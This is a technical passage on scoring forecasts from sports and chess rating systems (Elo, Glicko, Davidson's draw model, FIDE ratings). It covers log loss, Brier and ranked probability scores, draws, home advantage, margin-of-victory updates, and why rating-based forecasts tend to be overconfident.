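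The choice of scoring measure can change which rating system ranks higher. In Stephenson's chess tests, his own variant of Glicko had a lower log loss than Glicko in both 2006 and 2007, but a higher absolute error. The variant pulls each player's rating toward the opponents' ratings, which keeps forecasts closer to 50%, and absolute error probably penalized this.

Proper scores can also rank the same forecasts differently. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, notes that there is no clear criterion for choosing among them, and shows that log loss favours errors toward more uncertainty. If the true win probability is 0.76, forecasts of 0.66 and 0.86 are equally far off and have the same expected Brier score, 0.192. Their expected log losses are 0.575 and 0.586, so the more cautious forecast scores better. Log loss also has no upper limit, so a single wrong forecast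 made with certainty makes the average infinite. PlayerRatings avoids this by treating forecasts below 0.01 as 0.01 and those above 0.99 as 0.99, which caps the loss from one game at 4.6.

The share of correct picks is still useful when a system gives no probabilities, and so has no log loss or Brier score, as with the points list that the world volleyball federation used for beach volleyball. Glickman and colleagues compared that list with the rating systems by counting how often the higher-placed team won and by measuring how many places, on average, the winner stood above the loser on each list.

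### Calibration curves

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. To check this, Glickman and colleagues sorted the scored matches by the favourite's predicted probability of winning and split them into ten groups. For each group they plotted the favourites' actual share of wins against the forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval. The points for a well-calibrated system fall on the diagonal. All four systems were reasonably close to it, but each overrated its heaviest favourites.

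Confidence intervals are needed to judge whether a gap between forecasts and results could be due to chance. If a group has 100 games with forecasts near 0.76 and the favourites win 70, their win rate is 0.06 below the forecast. The standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24/100) = 0.043, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 games and 700 wins, the gap is the same but the standard error is 0.0135, so chance is a very poor explanation.

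Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose favourites win 90% of the games in one half of a season and 62% in the other, because the pairings differ. A forecaster who gives the favourite a 0.76 chance in every game is perfectly calibrated over the season. Another who says 0.90 and 0.62 at the right times is also perfectly calibrated and picks the same winners, but has a better log loss, 0.495 instead of 0.551. Log loss and the Brier score each combine calibration and the ability to separate safer favourites from riskier ones in a single number, and the calibration curve helps to show which of the two is causing a poor score.

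### Draws and the binomial deviance

Elo and Glicko forecast an expected score E, so testers usually count a draw as half a win and half a loss:

$$\text{loss for a draw} = -\tfrac12\ln E - \tfrac12\ln(1-E)$$

When a draw is counted as half a win and half a loss, its log loss is 0.851 at an expected score (E) of 0.76. The lowest possible loss on a draw is 0.693, at E = 0.50, which is also the loss from a 50% forecast on any game. If 40% of the games in a chess event are draws, even someone who knew every result in advance would have an average loss of 0.277. In tennis, which has no draws, that person's loss would be zero. Comparing log losses for chess and tennis therefore doesn't show which game a system forecasts better.

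Brier scores have the opposite problem, since a forecast of 0.50 gets a perfect score when the game is drawn. Suppose a player's expected score is 0.60 and the system forecasts exactly that. The average Brier score is 0.24 if there are no draws, 0.19 if 20% of the games are draws, and 0.09 if 60% are. The average log loss is 0.673 in all three cases. So a sport with more draws looks more predictable on the Brier score even when the forecasts are no better.

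When FIDE and the consulting firm Deloitte sponsored a chess-rating contest on Kaggle, Glickman suggested the score, and the organisers called it the binomial deviance. The Go forum thread quotes its definition, in which Y is White's result (1, 0.5 or 0) and E is White's expected score:

$$-\left[\,Y\log_{10}E + (1-Y)\log_{10}(1-E)\,\right]$$

This is log loss with draws as half-wins, but in base-10 logarithms, so every value is smaller by a factor of 2.303. For games without draws, textbook deviance is twice the natural-log loss. PlayerRatings rescales the same quantity so that a 50% prediction scores 100. The scale doesn't affect how systems rank, but figures on different scales have to be converted before they can be compared.

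| Forecast and result | Natural log | Base 10 | Coin flip = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, any result | 0.693 | 0.301 | 100 |
| 0.76, win | 0.274 | 0.119 | 39.6 |
| 0.76, draw | 0.851 | 0.369 | 122.7 |
| 0.76, loss | 1.427 | 0.620 | 205.9 |

Publications don't always state the base of the logarithm they use for log loss. Glickman and colleagues report a mean log loss of about 0.265 for Elo, which must be in base 10 because Elo also picked the wrong winner in 31.8% of those matches. With that many misses, a well-calibrated system has a log loss of at least 0.44 in natural logs, which it would reach by being certain and right about 36% of the matches and giving each side a 50% chance in the other 64%. The reported figure converts to 0.611 in natural logs.

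### Forecasts of a win, a draw and a loss

A football forecast normally gives probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Log loss works the same way with three outcomes as with two, because it uses only the probability given to the actual result. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of all three probabilities.

Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules for Assessing Probabilistic Football Forecast*, objected that both scores ignore the order of the results. A draw lies between a home win and an away win. If the home side wins, they argued, a forecaster who gave the draw a good chance was less wrong than one who gave it to the away side. They recommended the ranked probability score (RPS), which compares cumulative probabilities: first the chance of a home win, then the chance of a home win or a draw. For three outcomes it simplifies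 to

$$\text{RPS} = \tfrac12\left[(p_H - e_H)^2 + (p_A - e_A)^2\right]$$

where p_H and p_A are the forecast chances of a home and an away win, and each e is 1 if that result happened and 0 if it didn't. Here are four possible forecasts for a match that the home side won:

| Home / draw / away | Log loss | Brier (three results) | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.380 | 0.145 |
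| 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.380 | 0.170 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.598 | 0.335 | 0.106 |
| 0.58 / 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.268 | 0.119 |

The forecasts in the top two rows differ only in how they split the other 50%, and only the RPS scores them differently. In the bottom two rows, the forecast of 0.58 scores better on log loss and the Brier score because it gave the actual result the higher probability, while the forecast of 0.55 scores better on the RPS because it gave the away side so little probability.

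Constantinou and Fenton based their case for the RPS on five invented matches. For each match they chose a result and two competing forecasts, then argued from general reasoning which forecast was better. Of the scores they tried, only the RPS rated the forecast they preferred as better in all five matches. It became perhaps the most widely used score for football forecasts.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes the reasoning behind those five verdicts. In one match both forecasts gave the home win the same probability, and in another the supposedly better forecast gave the home win a lower probability. He argues that taking the order of the outcomes into account does not help with the usual purposes of scoring a forecast. In his comparison, log loss outperformed both the RPS and the Brier score.

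Wheatcroft has the better argument. If two forecasters both gave a home win 50%, a home win is no evidence for one over the other. Any mistake in how they split the rest between draws and away wins will affect their scores when a match ends in a draw or away win. The RPS is also a proper score, so over enough matches it too will favour the forecaster with the true probabilities. The important practical difference between scores is how many matches they need to identify the better forecaster, which can't be determined from five invented matches.

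### Why a good score depends on the pairings

A log loss of 0.65 might be good or bad, depending on how evenly matched the players are. The table shows the scores of a perfect forecaster, who knows every true probability, when all games have the same rating gap and none end in a draw.

| Rating gap in every game | True chance of the favourite | Correct picks | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
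| 0 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 57% | 0.683 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 64% | 0.653 | 0.230 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 76% | 0.551 | 0.183 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 91% | 0.305 | 0.083 |

If a site always pairs players 50 points apart, nobody can pick the winner more than 57% of the time in the long run. The more evenly a site matches players, the closer every system's accuracy gets to 50%, as TrueSkill's did on the Halo 5 matches.

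Most real games involve some matching of this kind. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* measured the correlation between opponents' ratings in several sets of games and found 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.46 in the strategy game StarCraft, 0.40 in online chess and 0.19 in professional tennis. StarCraft had the lowest losses of any game in the study despite its high correlation, so matching isn't the only influence on the loss. The range of skill among the players and the amount of luck in the game also matter.

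A score needs to be compared with a baseline forecast for the same games, and a coin flip is the weakest baseline. If home teams win 60% of a league's matches, a forecaster who gives every home team a 0.60 chance has a log loss of 0.673 without any information about the teams. A rating system that scores 0.670 improves very little on that forecast. An older rating system is a harder baseline to beat, and a bookmaker's odds are usually harder still.

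### How many games a comparison needs

Results are noisy, and the differences between good systems are small. Suppose that the favourite's true chance is 0.70 in every game, and one forecaster says 0.70 while another says 0.66. When the favourite wins, the first forecaster's log loss is lower by ln(0.70/0.66) = 0.0588. When the favourite loses, it is higher by ln(0.34/0.30) = 0.1252. The average advantage per game is

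$$0.7 \times 0.0588 - 0.3 \times 0.1252 = 0.0036$$

The standard deviation of the difference is 0.0843 per game, 23 times as large as the advantage. Over n games the standard error of the average is 0.0843/√n, so the advantage reaches two standard errors when n is about 2,100. With the Brier score, it takes about the same number of games. At that point the measured advantage has only a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors, and an 80% chance takes about 4,300 games. Counting correct picks can't distinguish the forecasters over any number of games, because both pick the same winner every time.

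The number of games needed to tell two forecasts apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. Telling 0.70 from 0.60 takes about 350 games, and telling it from 0.68 takes about 8,500. If one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the number needed is roughly eight divided by the difference in log loss. In Stephenson's 2007 test, Glicko's log loss was lower than Elo's by 0.0008, which would take at least 10,000 games to detect. His chess data averaged more than 160,000 games a year, but most sports leagues would need decades to play 10,000. Sonas thought the biggest flaw in his 2010 contest was that it had too few games, both for tuning the entries and for scoring them.

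These numbers apply when the tester scores both forecasters on the same games, subtracts one's loss from the other's for each game, and calculates the mean of the differences and its standard error. Most of the luck cancels because an upset raises both forecasters' losses. If the tester scored the forecasters that predicted 0.70 and 0.66 on separate sets of games, telling them apart would take about 73,000 games each.

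Correct picks can also be compared with a paired test, McNemar's test, which uses only the games on which two systems picked different winners. Glickman and colleagues applied it to 783 matches from 2015. The federation's points list picked the wrong winner in 35.6% of them and Stephenson's system in 31.4%, a difference of 33 matches. If the two error rates had come from separate sets of matches, the difference would have been 1.8 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. The paired test gave a probability of 0.019 that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. This implies that the systems disagreed on roughly 190 matches, of which Stephenson's system got about 110 right and the points list about 80.

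A standard error calculated game by game is usually too small, whether or not the comparison is paired, because the same players appear in many games. If a system underrates an improving junior, its predictions for that junior will be too low in every game the junior plays that month, so 20 such games provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones. A safer method is to average the score differences within each tournament or month and calculate the standard error from those averages.

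## Adding draws, home advantage and margin of victory

A football forecast needs more than an expected score of 0.70, which gives no separate chance of a draw and may ignore which team is at home. The ratings behind it may also treat a 1–0 win like a 5–0 win. Modellers can correct each of these problems, but some corrections improve accuracy much more than others.

### The draws that Elo assumes

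Elo's update counts a draw as half a point and never needs a draw probability. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked backward and looked for win, draw and loss probabilities that would make the update an exact gradient step. With E as the expected score, they are

$$P(\text{win}) = E^2 \qquad P(\text{draw}) = 2E(1-E) \qquad P(\text{loss}) = (1-E)^2$$

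These are the chances of each result if a game consists of two independent coin flips, each worth half a point, and the player wins each flip with probability E. The player's average score is then E, as it should be. The log penalty is −2 ln E after a win, −2 ln(1 − E) after a loss, and −ln E − ln(1 − E) − ln 2 after a draw. In all three cases its slope is −2(S − E)/s, twice the slope for a game without draws, and the factor of two can be included in K.

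These probabilities are poorly suited to forecasting. They imply that two equal opponents (E = 0.5) draw half their games, whereas teams in the English Premier League drew about a quarter of their matches over the ten seasons that Szczecinski and Djebbi studied.

In 2026 Szczecinski extended the result to games with more than three outcomes. A probability model matches Elo's update exactly only if the scores for the outcomes are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The model again consists of coin flips, one fewer than the number of outcomes. Volleyball has six outcomes, from 0–3 to 3–0, so Elo with evenly spaced scores assumes five flips. A team would beat an equal opponent 3–0 only by winning all five, which happens once in 32 matches. Football league points, with three for a win and one for a draw, are not evenly spaced, so no probability model matches Elo's update exactly when it uses them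 as scores.

### Davidson's model and one football match

A better forecast needs a parameter for how common draws are. One common choice is a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, which extends the Bradley-Terry model. Let a be the rating gap at which a win is ten times as likely as a loss, and let x = 10^(gap/2a). Then

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{x}{x + 1/x + \kappa} \qquad P(\text{draw}) = \frac{\kappa}{x + 1/x + \kappa} \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{1/x}{x + 1/x + \kappa}$$

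With κ = 0 there are no draws and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Elo's implied probabilities correspond to κ = 2. Equal opponents have x = 1 and draw with probability κ/(2 + κ). If they draw a share p of their games, then κ = 2p/(1 − p). A Premier League draw rate of 0.25 gives κ ≈ 0.67.

Davidson's model also needs a different scale. Ratings from an ordinary Elo system already fit the expected-score curve with a 400-point scale, and Davidson's model should keep that curve. Szczecinski matches the slopes of the two curves at a rating gap of zero, which gives a scale of a = 400/(1 + κ/2), or 300 points for κ = 0.67.

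Suppose a team plays on neutral ground against opponents rated 150 points lower. Then x is 10^0.25 = 1.778, 1/x is 0.562, and the denominator is 3.007. The first row of the table gives the forecast. The other rows show the results if the forecaster forgets to change the scale or uses Elo's implied probabilities.

| Forecast for a 150-point gap | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
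| Davidson, κ = 0.67, a = 300 | 59.1% | 22.2% | 18.7% | 0.702 |
| Davidson, κ = 0.67, a = 400 | 53.9% | 23.3% | 22.7% | 0.656 |
| Elo's implied model | 49.5% | 41.7% | 8.8% | 0.703 |

Elo's formula gives an expected score of 0.703. The top and bottom rows both have almost exactly this score, but their probabilities of an underdog win differ by a factor of two.

The draw parameter has a large effect on forecast scores. Using national-team matches and FIFA's published ratings, Szczecinski set the draw parameter and scale from the frequency of each result in 2,000 earlier matches, then scored the forecasts on about 1,700 later ones. Elo's implied model had a log loss of 0.998, not far below the 1.099 from giving each outcome a probability of one third. Setting the two parameters this way reduced the log loss to 0.904.

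Changing the ratings themselves to allow for draws improves the forecasts much less. Szczecinski and Djebbi built κ-Elo, a version of Elo whose updates use the expected score from Davidson's model, and tested it on the second half of each of the ten Premier League seasons. With κ = 1 in both the updates and the forecasts, its log loss averaged 0.983, compared with 0.982 for ordinary Elo ratings with κ = 1 in the forecasts alone. With κ = 0.7 in both, κ-Elo averaged 0.973.

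They still recommended κ = 1 because they found it counterintuitive that, at lower values, a match between equals is less likely to end in a draw than in a win for a given side. But a 25% draw rate implies exactly this, since each side then wins 37.5% of the time. Their own results favour κ = 0.7, which did better than κ = 1 in five seasons, tied in four and did worse in one.

A second objection is that Davidson's model can ignore draws when estimating the gap between two players. If A has beaten B three times and lost once, the model estimates three-to-one odds of a win over a loss, and 96 additional draws leave that estimate unchanged. On Elo's curve, the 96 draws would cut the estimated gap from 191 points to 7. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) argues that so many draws between the same two players should affect the estimate. The objection applies when a modeller estimates κ from that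 pair alone. If κ is fixed for the whole pool, as in κ-Elo, the 96 draws are evidence that the players are close and pull their ratings together.

Sports modellers more often treat a draw as a performance difference too small to separate the sides, as TrueSkill does with its draw margin. Szczecinski and Djebbi chose Davidson's model because it contains Elo as a special case, and they don't claim that it fits results better.

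### Draws between strong players

In all these models the chance of a draw depends only on the rating gap, but in chess it also depends on how strong the players are. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games played in international tournaments from 1995 to 2007 by players within 200 points of each other. For a given gap, the chance of a draw rose with the players' average rating, most clearly among the strongest.

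His model lets κ grow with that average. He fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments of 2006 to 2019. For two players rated 1500, κ is 0.62, and it rises by about 13% for every 174 points of average rating. Evenly matched players rated 1500 draw 24% of their games if neither has the advantage of the white pieces, and a pair rated about 1850 draw 28%. (The paper prints 49% for the stronger pair, but its own formula gives 28%.)

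Glickman compared versions of the model by the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures how well a model fits and penalizes complexity, so lower is better. The full model had a DIC of 43,821, compared with 44,658 for a version with a constant draw parameter and a constant advantage for White. The difference is equivalent to about 0.017 in log loss per game, but it comes from the games he used to fit the model, so it probably overstates the improvement on new games. The DIC values are also noisy. A version with no advantage for White did better by 130 points than one with a constant advantage, although the two are identical when the constant is zero. There is much stronger evidence that draws depend on strength, because the 95% interval for the growth rate of κ is 10.8% to 14.8% per 174 points, which excludes zero.

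Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, has far more draws. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF, 2025) adopted the same draw formula in its November 2025 algorithm, with parameters that give equal opponents a 60% chance of a draw when both are rated 1500 and 80% when both are rated 2500. The table compares the two sets of parameters, leaving out White's advantage.

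| Rating of both players | κ, US Open | Draws, US Open | κ, correspondence | Draws, correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.62 | 24% | 3.0 | 60% |
| 2000 | 0.88 | 31% | 4.9 | 71% |
| 2500 | 1.25 | 38% | 8.0 | 80% |

The federation's strongest players actually draw more than 80% of their games. The federation deliberately set the figure slightly low, partly because some strong players may draw less often and partly so that the opponent's rating would still affect rating changes.

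The rest of the algorithm extends Glicko. To allow for uncertainty about an opponent, it calculates each probability twice, once with the opponent's rating one RD higher and once with it one RD lower, and averages the two. It then moves the player's rating to make the actual results more likely. In the federation's example, a player rated 1900 with an RD of 80 moves to 1904 after beating an opponent rated 1750, drawing with one rated 2000 and losing to one rated 2300.

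Under ordinary Glicko, the player's expected score from these three games is 1.14, so the actual score of 1.5 would have raised the rating to 1911. The correspondence algorithm's expected score is 1.37, mostly because it includes a good chance of a draw with the 2300, which raises the expected score in that game from 0.09 to 0.34. Losing that game therefore lowers the rating more, and beating the 1750 still raises it a lot. The RD falls from 80 to 78, compared with 76 under Glicko, because a game that was very likely to be drawn provides less information about either player.

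In other systems, such as Elo, adding 500 points to every rating would not change the forecasts, but with this approach it would raise every predicted draw rate unless someone also reset the draw parameter. So if ratings inflate over the years, the predicted draw rates rise too.

### Home advantage

The standard way to handle home advantage is to add a fixed number of points H to the home side's rating before calculating the forecast:

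$$E_{\text{home}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\text{gap} + H)/400}}$$

The World Football Elo Ratings, a website that rates national teams, uses H = 100, which gives a home team an expected score of 0.64 against an equally rated opponent. The American news site FiveThirtyEight also used 100 points for professional basketball, and originally used 65 for American football, which gives an expected score of 0.59. Home advantage also affects the update, so with H = 100 a team gains 0.36 × K points for beating an equally rated team at home and 0.64 × K for beating one away.

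In the football example, a team rated 50 points above its opponents and playing at home has the same effective gap of 150, and so the same 59% chance of winning. If the team plays away instead, the effective gap becomes −50, and its chances are 31% for a win, 25% for a draw and 45% for a loss.

For the Premier League, Szczecinski and Djebbi set home advantage at 0.3 times the scale, which makes a home win twice as likely as an away win when the teams are equal. With κ = 0.7, the home side wins 50% of these matches, draws 25% and loses 25%. Those results correspond to an advantage of about 90 points on Elo's usual scale, close to the 100 points used for national teams.

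Adding a home term improved predictions modestly. In the test on national-team matches, adding it after the adjustment for draws reduced log loss from 0.904 to 0.894, about a tenth of the gain from that adjustment. Some of those matches took place on neutral ground, where the term has no effect. Szczecinski got a similar gain, from 0.999 to 0.990, in a simulation with K = 20 in which every match had a home side.

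His simulation also left home advantage out of the Elo updates and included it only in the forecasts. With all the forecast's parameters fitted to past results, the log loss was 0.987, compared with 0.984 for a rating method that knew the true home advantage and draw parameter. The omission did little harm because the simulated players met at random, so each was at home about half the time and the errors cancelled. If a national team hosts most of its friendlies, updates that ignore home advantage would make its rating too high.

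In chess, the equivalent of home advantage is having the white pieces and moving first. Glickman estimated that when two players rated 1500 meet, White wins 1.2 games for every one that Black wins, or 54.5% of the games that aren't drawn. By his conversion, this advantage is worth about 32 rating points. Once draws are counted, White's expected score is 0.535, which ordinary Elo would give for a gap of 24 points, so 24 is the better number to add in a standard Elo formula.

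Glickman's model also lets White's advantage grow with strength, on the theory that better players are better at exploiting the first move. For two players rated about 1850, the advantage is 38 points, which corresponds to White winning 55.4% of decisive games. But the 95% interval for this growth starts at zero, so the advantage may not grow with strength. The correspondence federation's standard algorithm leaves out White's advantage.

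### Scaling K by the margin

A 5–0 win is better evidence of strength than a 1–0 win, and the simplest way to use this is to make K larger after a big win. The World Football Elo Ratings multiply K by 1.5 for a two-goal win and by 1.75 for a three-goal win, and the multiplier rises by 0.125 for each further goal. Before this adjustment, K runs from 20 for friendlies to 60 for World Cup finals matches. In a qualifier, where K is 40, a home side with an effective lead of 150 points gains 11.9 points for winning 1–0 and 20.8 for winning 3–0.

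Multiplying K by the margin of victory creates a problem when one side is much stronger. Favourites tend to win by larger margins than they lose by, so a favourite's rating rises on average even when it is already correct.

FiveThirtyEight's formula for American football corrects for this. With K = 20, it multiplied the update by

$$\ln(\text{margin} + 1) \times \frac{2.2}{0.001\,D + 2.2}$$

where D is the winner's rating minus the loser's, including home advantage. The logarithm makes each extra point count for less, so a 28-point win counts 1.6 times as much as a 7-point win, not four times as much. The fraction reduces the update when the favourite wins and increases it when the underdog does.

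Suppose a team with a 200-point lead wins 76% of its games, by 12 points each time, and loses the rest by 7. With the logarithm alone, its rating would rise by an average of 1.8 points a game, or about 30 points over a 17-game season, even though it was correct at the start. The correction reduces the average rise to 0.2 points a game.

For basketball the site used a different multiplier:

$$\frac{(\text{margin} + 3)^{0.8}}{7.5 + 0.006\,D}$$

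Between equal teams this is 1.04 for a 10-point win and 1.64 for a 20-point win. The denominator does the same job as before.

### Comparing the margin with expectations

A multiplier can reduce a favourite's gain, but it never makes a winning team lose points. Another approach is to forecast the margin and adjust the ratings by the difference between the actual and expected margins. A favourite expected to win by more than one goal then loses points if it wins by only one.

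*Extension of the Elo rating system to margin of victory* (Stephanie Kovalchik, 2020) describes four ways to use margins. The linear model uses only the gap between the actual and expected margin, and the joint additive model adds that to Elo's ordinary correction for winning or losing. The multiplicative model scales the ordinary correction by the size of the margin, like FiveThirtyEight's formula without the adjustment for favourites. The logistic model converts the margin into a score between 0 and 1, so that a narrow win counts as a little over half a point and a large win as almost a full point. After a narrow win by a heavy favourite, the multiplicative model raises the favourite's rating, while the linear and logistic models lower it.

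The logistic approach also works with margins of victory grouped into a few broad categories. In Szczecinski's example, based on Premier League results, a win by three goals or more scores 1, a smaller win 0.78, a draw 0.5 and a smaller defeat 0.22. A team with an expected score of 0.85 would lose points for winning 1–0.

Holý and Černý (2026), in *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports*, give a general recipe that covers these cases. Choose a probability model for whatever the game produces (a winner, a margin, a finishing order), and move each rating along the slope of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. For wins and losses with the logistic curve, this is Elo. For margins, they assume that each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, with averages of e^d and e^−d, where d is the rating gap times a constant.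 The update is then proportional to

$$\text{actual margin} - (e^{d} - e^{-d})$$

and the term in brackets is the expected margin. With d = 0.8, the favourite should score 2.2 goals and concede 0.45, for an expected margin of 1.8. Winning by one goal costs it 0.8 goals' worth of rating, and winning by three earns 1.2.

Because the same model forecasts every possible margin, it gives a draw probability, 31% for equal teams, without a separate parameter. However, equal teams in the model average one goal each, which is too low for most football leagues and far too low for basketball, so a forecaster would need to add a parameter for the typical score. The rating update also has no upper limit, so a single 9–0 result moves a rating a long way.

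Holý and Černý prove that if the ratings are correct, the expected update is zero for every player. FiveThirtyEight's correction only approximates this property. Holý and Černý also prove that if one player's rating is too high and everyone else's is correct, that rating will fall on average. Their aim was a fair rating, so they didn't test forecasts, and they object to including home advantage because they think it makes a rating less fair. Szczecinski's simulation suggests that a forecaster can meet this objection with little loss of accuracy by leaving home advantage out of the ratings and adding it to the forecast.

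Margin of Victory Differential Analysis (MOVDA), a 2025 method, predicts the margin from the rating gap and home advantage, using an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large gaps. It then adds the difference between the actual and predicted margins to Elo's usual update. On 13,619 professional basketball games from 2013 to 2023, its Brier score was 1.54% lower than TrueSkill's, and it picked the winner 0.58% more often. If TrueSkill's Brier score was around 0.22, the improvement is about 0.003. Some of that gain may come from home advantage, which standard TrueSkill doesn't include. A fairer test of what margins add would compare MOVDA with an Elo system that has the same home term.

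## Why the stated probabilities are often too confident or too cautious

If the formula that turns a rating gap into a probability has the wrong scale, its predictions will be too confident or too cautious, even if the system accounts for margin of victory and venue. Between October 2007 and August 2010, chess players with a 240-point advantage should have scored 80% according to FIDE's table, but they scored about 76%. Forecasts from ratings are usually too confident like this, because luck makes some ratings too high and others too low. A new ranking can instead be too cautious about favourites, because its ratings haven't had time to spread out.

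### Why the measured gap is usually too big

A rating equals the player's true strength plus an error. Even if the errors are as often positive as negative, they don't cancel out in a forecast.

Most players are near the middle of the pool, so true gaps of 150 points are more common than true gaps of 250. When two players' ratings differ by 200 points, the true gap is therefore more likely to be 150 than 250. The higher-rated player has probably been a little lucky and the other a little unlucky.

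Favourites would score less than Elo predicts even if the true gap averaged 200 points, because Elo's curve flattens as the gap grows. The expected score is 0.640 at a gap of 100 and 0.849 at a gap of 300. These average 0.745, which is less than the 0.760 for a gap of 200. *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2018), a post on a computer science blog, concludes from this that every simple forecasting curve overestimates the stronger player. A reader correctly replied that the argument assumes symmetrical errors. Football's world ranking is an exception because its errors are not symmetrical.

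Szczecinski combines both effects in one correction, which leaves the ratings alone and divides the gap by a larger scale when making a forecast. Write v for the variance of the rating errors and u for the variance of true strength among the players. The average true gap is then the measured gap divided by

$$a = 1 + \frac{v}{u}$$

and the true gap still varies around that average with a variance of 2v/a. The corrected scale is

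$$\hat{s} = s \times a \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{2v}{a\,(1.6\,s)^2}}$$

The factor a shrinks the gap, and the square root accounts for the remaining uncertainty, much as Glicko's factor g does. The 1.6 converts the logistic curve's scale to the normal curve's so that the variances can be added.

In Szczecinski's simulation, the true strengths of the 30 players had a standard deviation of 123 points. With K = 60, v is 5,220 and a is 1.34, so a measured gap of 200 points corresponds to a true gap of 149 on average. The square root adds another 5%, making the corrected scale 1.41 times the nominal one. The 200-point favourite's expected score falls from 0.760 to 0.693. With K = 20 the errors are smaller, so the scale grows by a factor of only 1.14 and the forecast is 0.734.

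Szczecinski checked the formula by searching for the scale that best fitted the simulated results:

| K | Scale factor from the formula | Best-fitting scale factor | Log loss, nominal scale | Log loss, best-fitting scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

(He prints 1.10 for the top left figure, but his formula gives 1.14.) Rescaling made no visible difference with K = 20 and a clear difference with K = 60, but the K = 60 forecasts were still worse. A wider scale stops forecasts from being too confident, but it can't recover information lost to noise.

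Home advantage needs separate treatment because it isn't a noisy estimate of a player's strength. Dividing both the rating gap and the home points by the larger scale understates the effect of playing at home. In the simulation with K = 60, home advantage was worth 61 points, which the formula increases to 82 before dividing by the larger scale.

### Why a wider scale doesn't fix the ratings

Szczecinski says that using the wider scale in Elo's updates too would be pointless, because it would merely rescale the ratings. Sonas (2020) similarly concluded in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* that if FIDE changed its table of expected scores, the ratings would shift and favourites would again score less than the table predicts.

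A short calculation shows why. After a game, the favourite's rating changes by δ = K(S − E) and the opponent's changes by −δ. The sum of the squares of the two ratings therefore changes by 2 × gap × δ + 2δ². The last term is never negative, so luck always tends to push ratings apart. They can stop spreading only if the other term is negative on average, which requires

$$\text{average of } \big[\text{gap} \times (E - S)\big] = K \times \text{average of } (S - E)^2$$

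Here E and S are the favourite's expected and actual scores. The right side is positive, so in any Elo pool that has settled, favourites must score less than the system expects, whatever curve it uses to turn rating gaps into expected scores. If the players in every game are 200 points apart, K is 20 and the average squared error is 0.18, favourites score 1.8 percentage points less than expected. The result assumes that both players have the same K and that nobody joins or leaves the pool.

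A federation may also choose its rating settings for reasons other than forecast accuracy. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, the correspondence chess federation found that the settings that gave the best forecasts made ratings fluctuate too much for a practical list. It chose steadier settings, under which a player's strength typically shifts by 25 points from one period to the next.

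### How far chess favourites fall short

Glickman's 1995 survey of chess ratings, quoted in *Do You Want to Know a Secret?*, found that players with a 200-point advantage scored about 72%, compared with the 76% the formula predicts. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, found a similar shortfall in 1.54 million FIDE games, nearly all those FIDE rated over almost three years. At every rating gap, the true difference in strength was about five-sixths of the difference in ratings. Correcting for this widens the scale from 400 to 480 points and lowers a 200-point favourite's expected score from 0.760 to 0.723. Szczecinski gives Sonas's factor as 1.25 instead of 1.2, which would make the expected score 0.715. With this correction, and without the 400-point rule, the logistic curve fitted the results well.

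The winning system in the 2010 Kaggle contest on chess forecasting also produced smaller gaps between players' ratings. *How I won the "Chess Ratings - Elo vs the Rest of the World" Competition* (2010) reports that the system's ratings were closer to the average than the official Elo ratings were.

Szczecinski attributes Sonas's result to estimation noise, but noise from the K-factor can explain at most half of it. FIDE usually used K = 15 at the time, and with that value Szczecinski's formula gives a scale factor of 1.10 for his simulated players. The factor would be smaller for FIDE's players, whose strengths vary much more.

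A reader of Sonas's article suggested another cause, the 400-point rule, which caps the favourite's expected score at 92%. A strong player who could score 98% against very weak opponents would gain points from those games on average and become overrated. Later figures in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) support this only for top players. In 2010 and 2011, favourites rated 2400 or more scored over 95% in games that the rule affected. Favourites below 2400 averaged 92% or less in every period he checked, so the rule didn't inflate their ratings on average.

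For the most extreme gaps, the rule made FIDE's forecasts too cautious. Players with an advantage of 700 points or more scored about 98%.

In about 2.1 million games between strong players (rated 2000 or more), Berg found that favourites again scored less than predicted. White scored on average 0.041 more than Elo's formula predicted, but this advantage vanished when the opponent was rated 417 points lower. In nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, however, the higher-rated program scored more than predicted. The ratings should be less noisy there, because each version of a program played about 280 of these games on average and its strength didn't change. That could explain why the higher-rated programs didn't score less than predicted, but not why they scored more, and Berg offers no explanation.

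### Deflation and the lifting of FIDE's ratings

The shortfall has grown since Sonas's first study. In games from 2017 to 2019, players rated in the 1900s were expected to score 74.4% against opponents rated 1600 to 1899, but they scored 68.3%. A player with K = 20 would lose about 12 rating points on average over ten such games. Over the five years before Sonas's 2024 report, 200-point favourites in the whole pool scored 68%, which Elo's formula predicts for a gap of 131 points.

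FIDE's ratings had fallen most among the lowest-rated players, which widened the gaps between strong and weak players. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) points out that an equal fall in all ratings would have left every gap unchanged. Sonas calls the uneven fall "downward expansion", a more accurate name than deflation.

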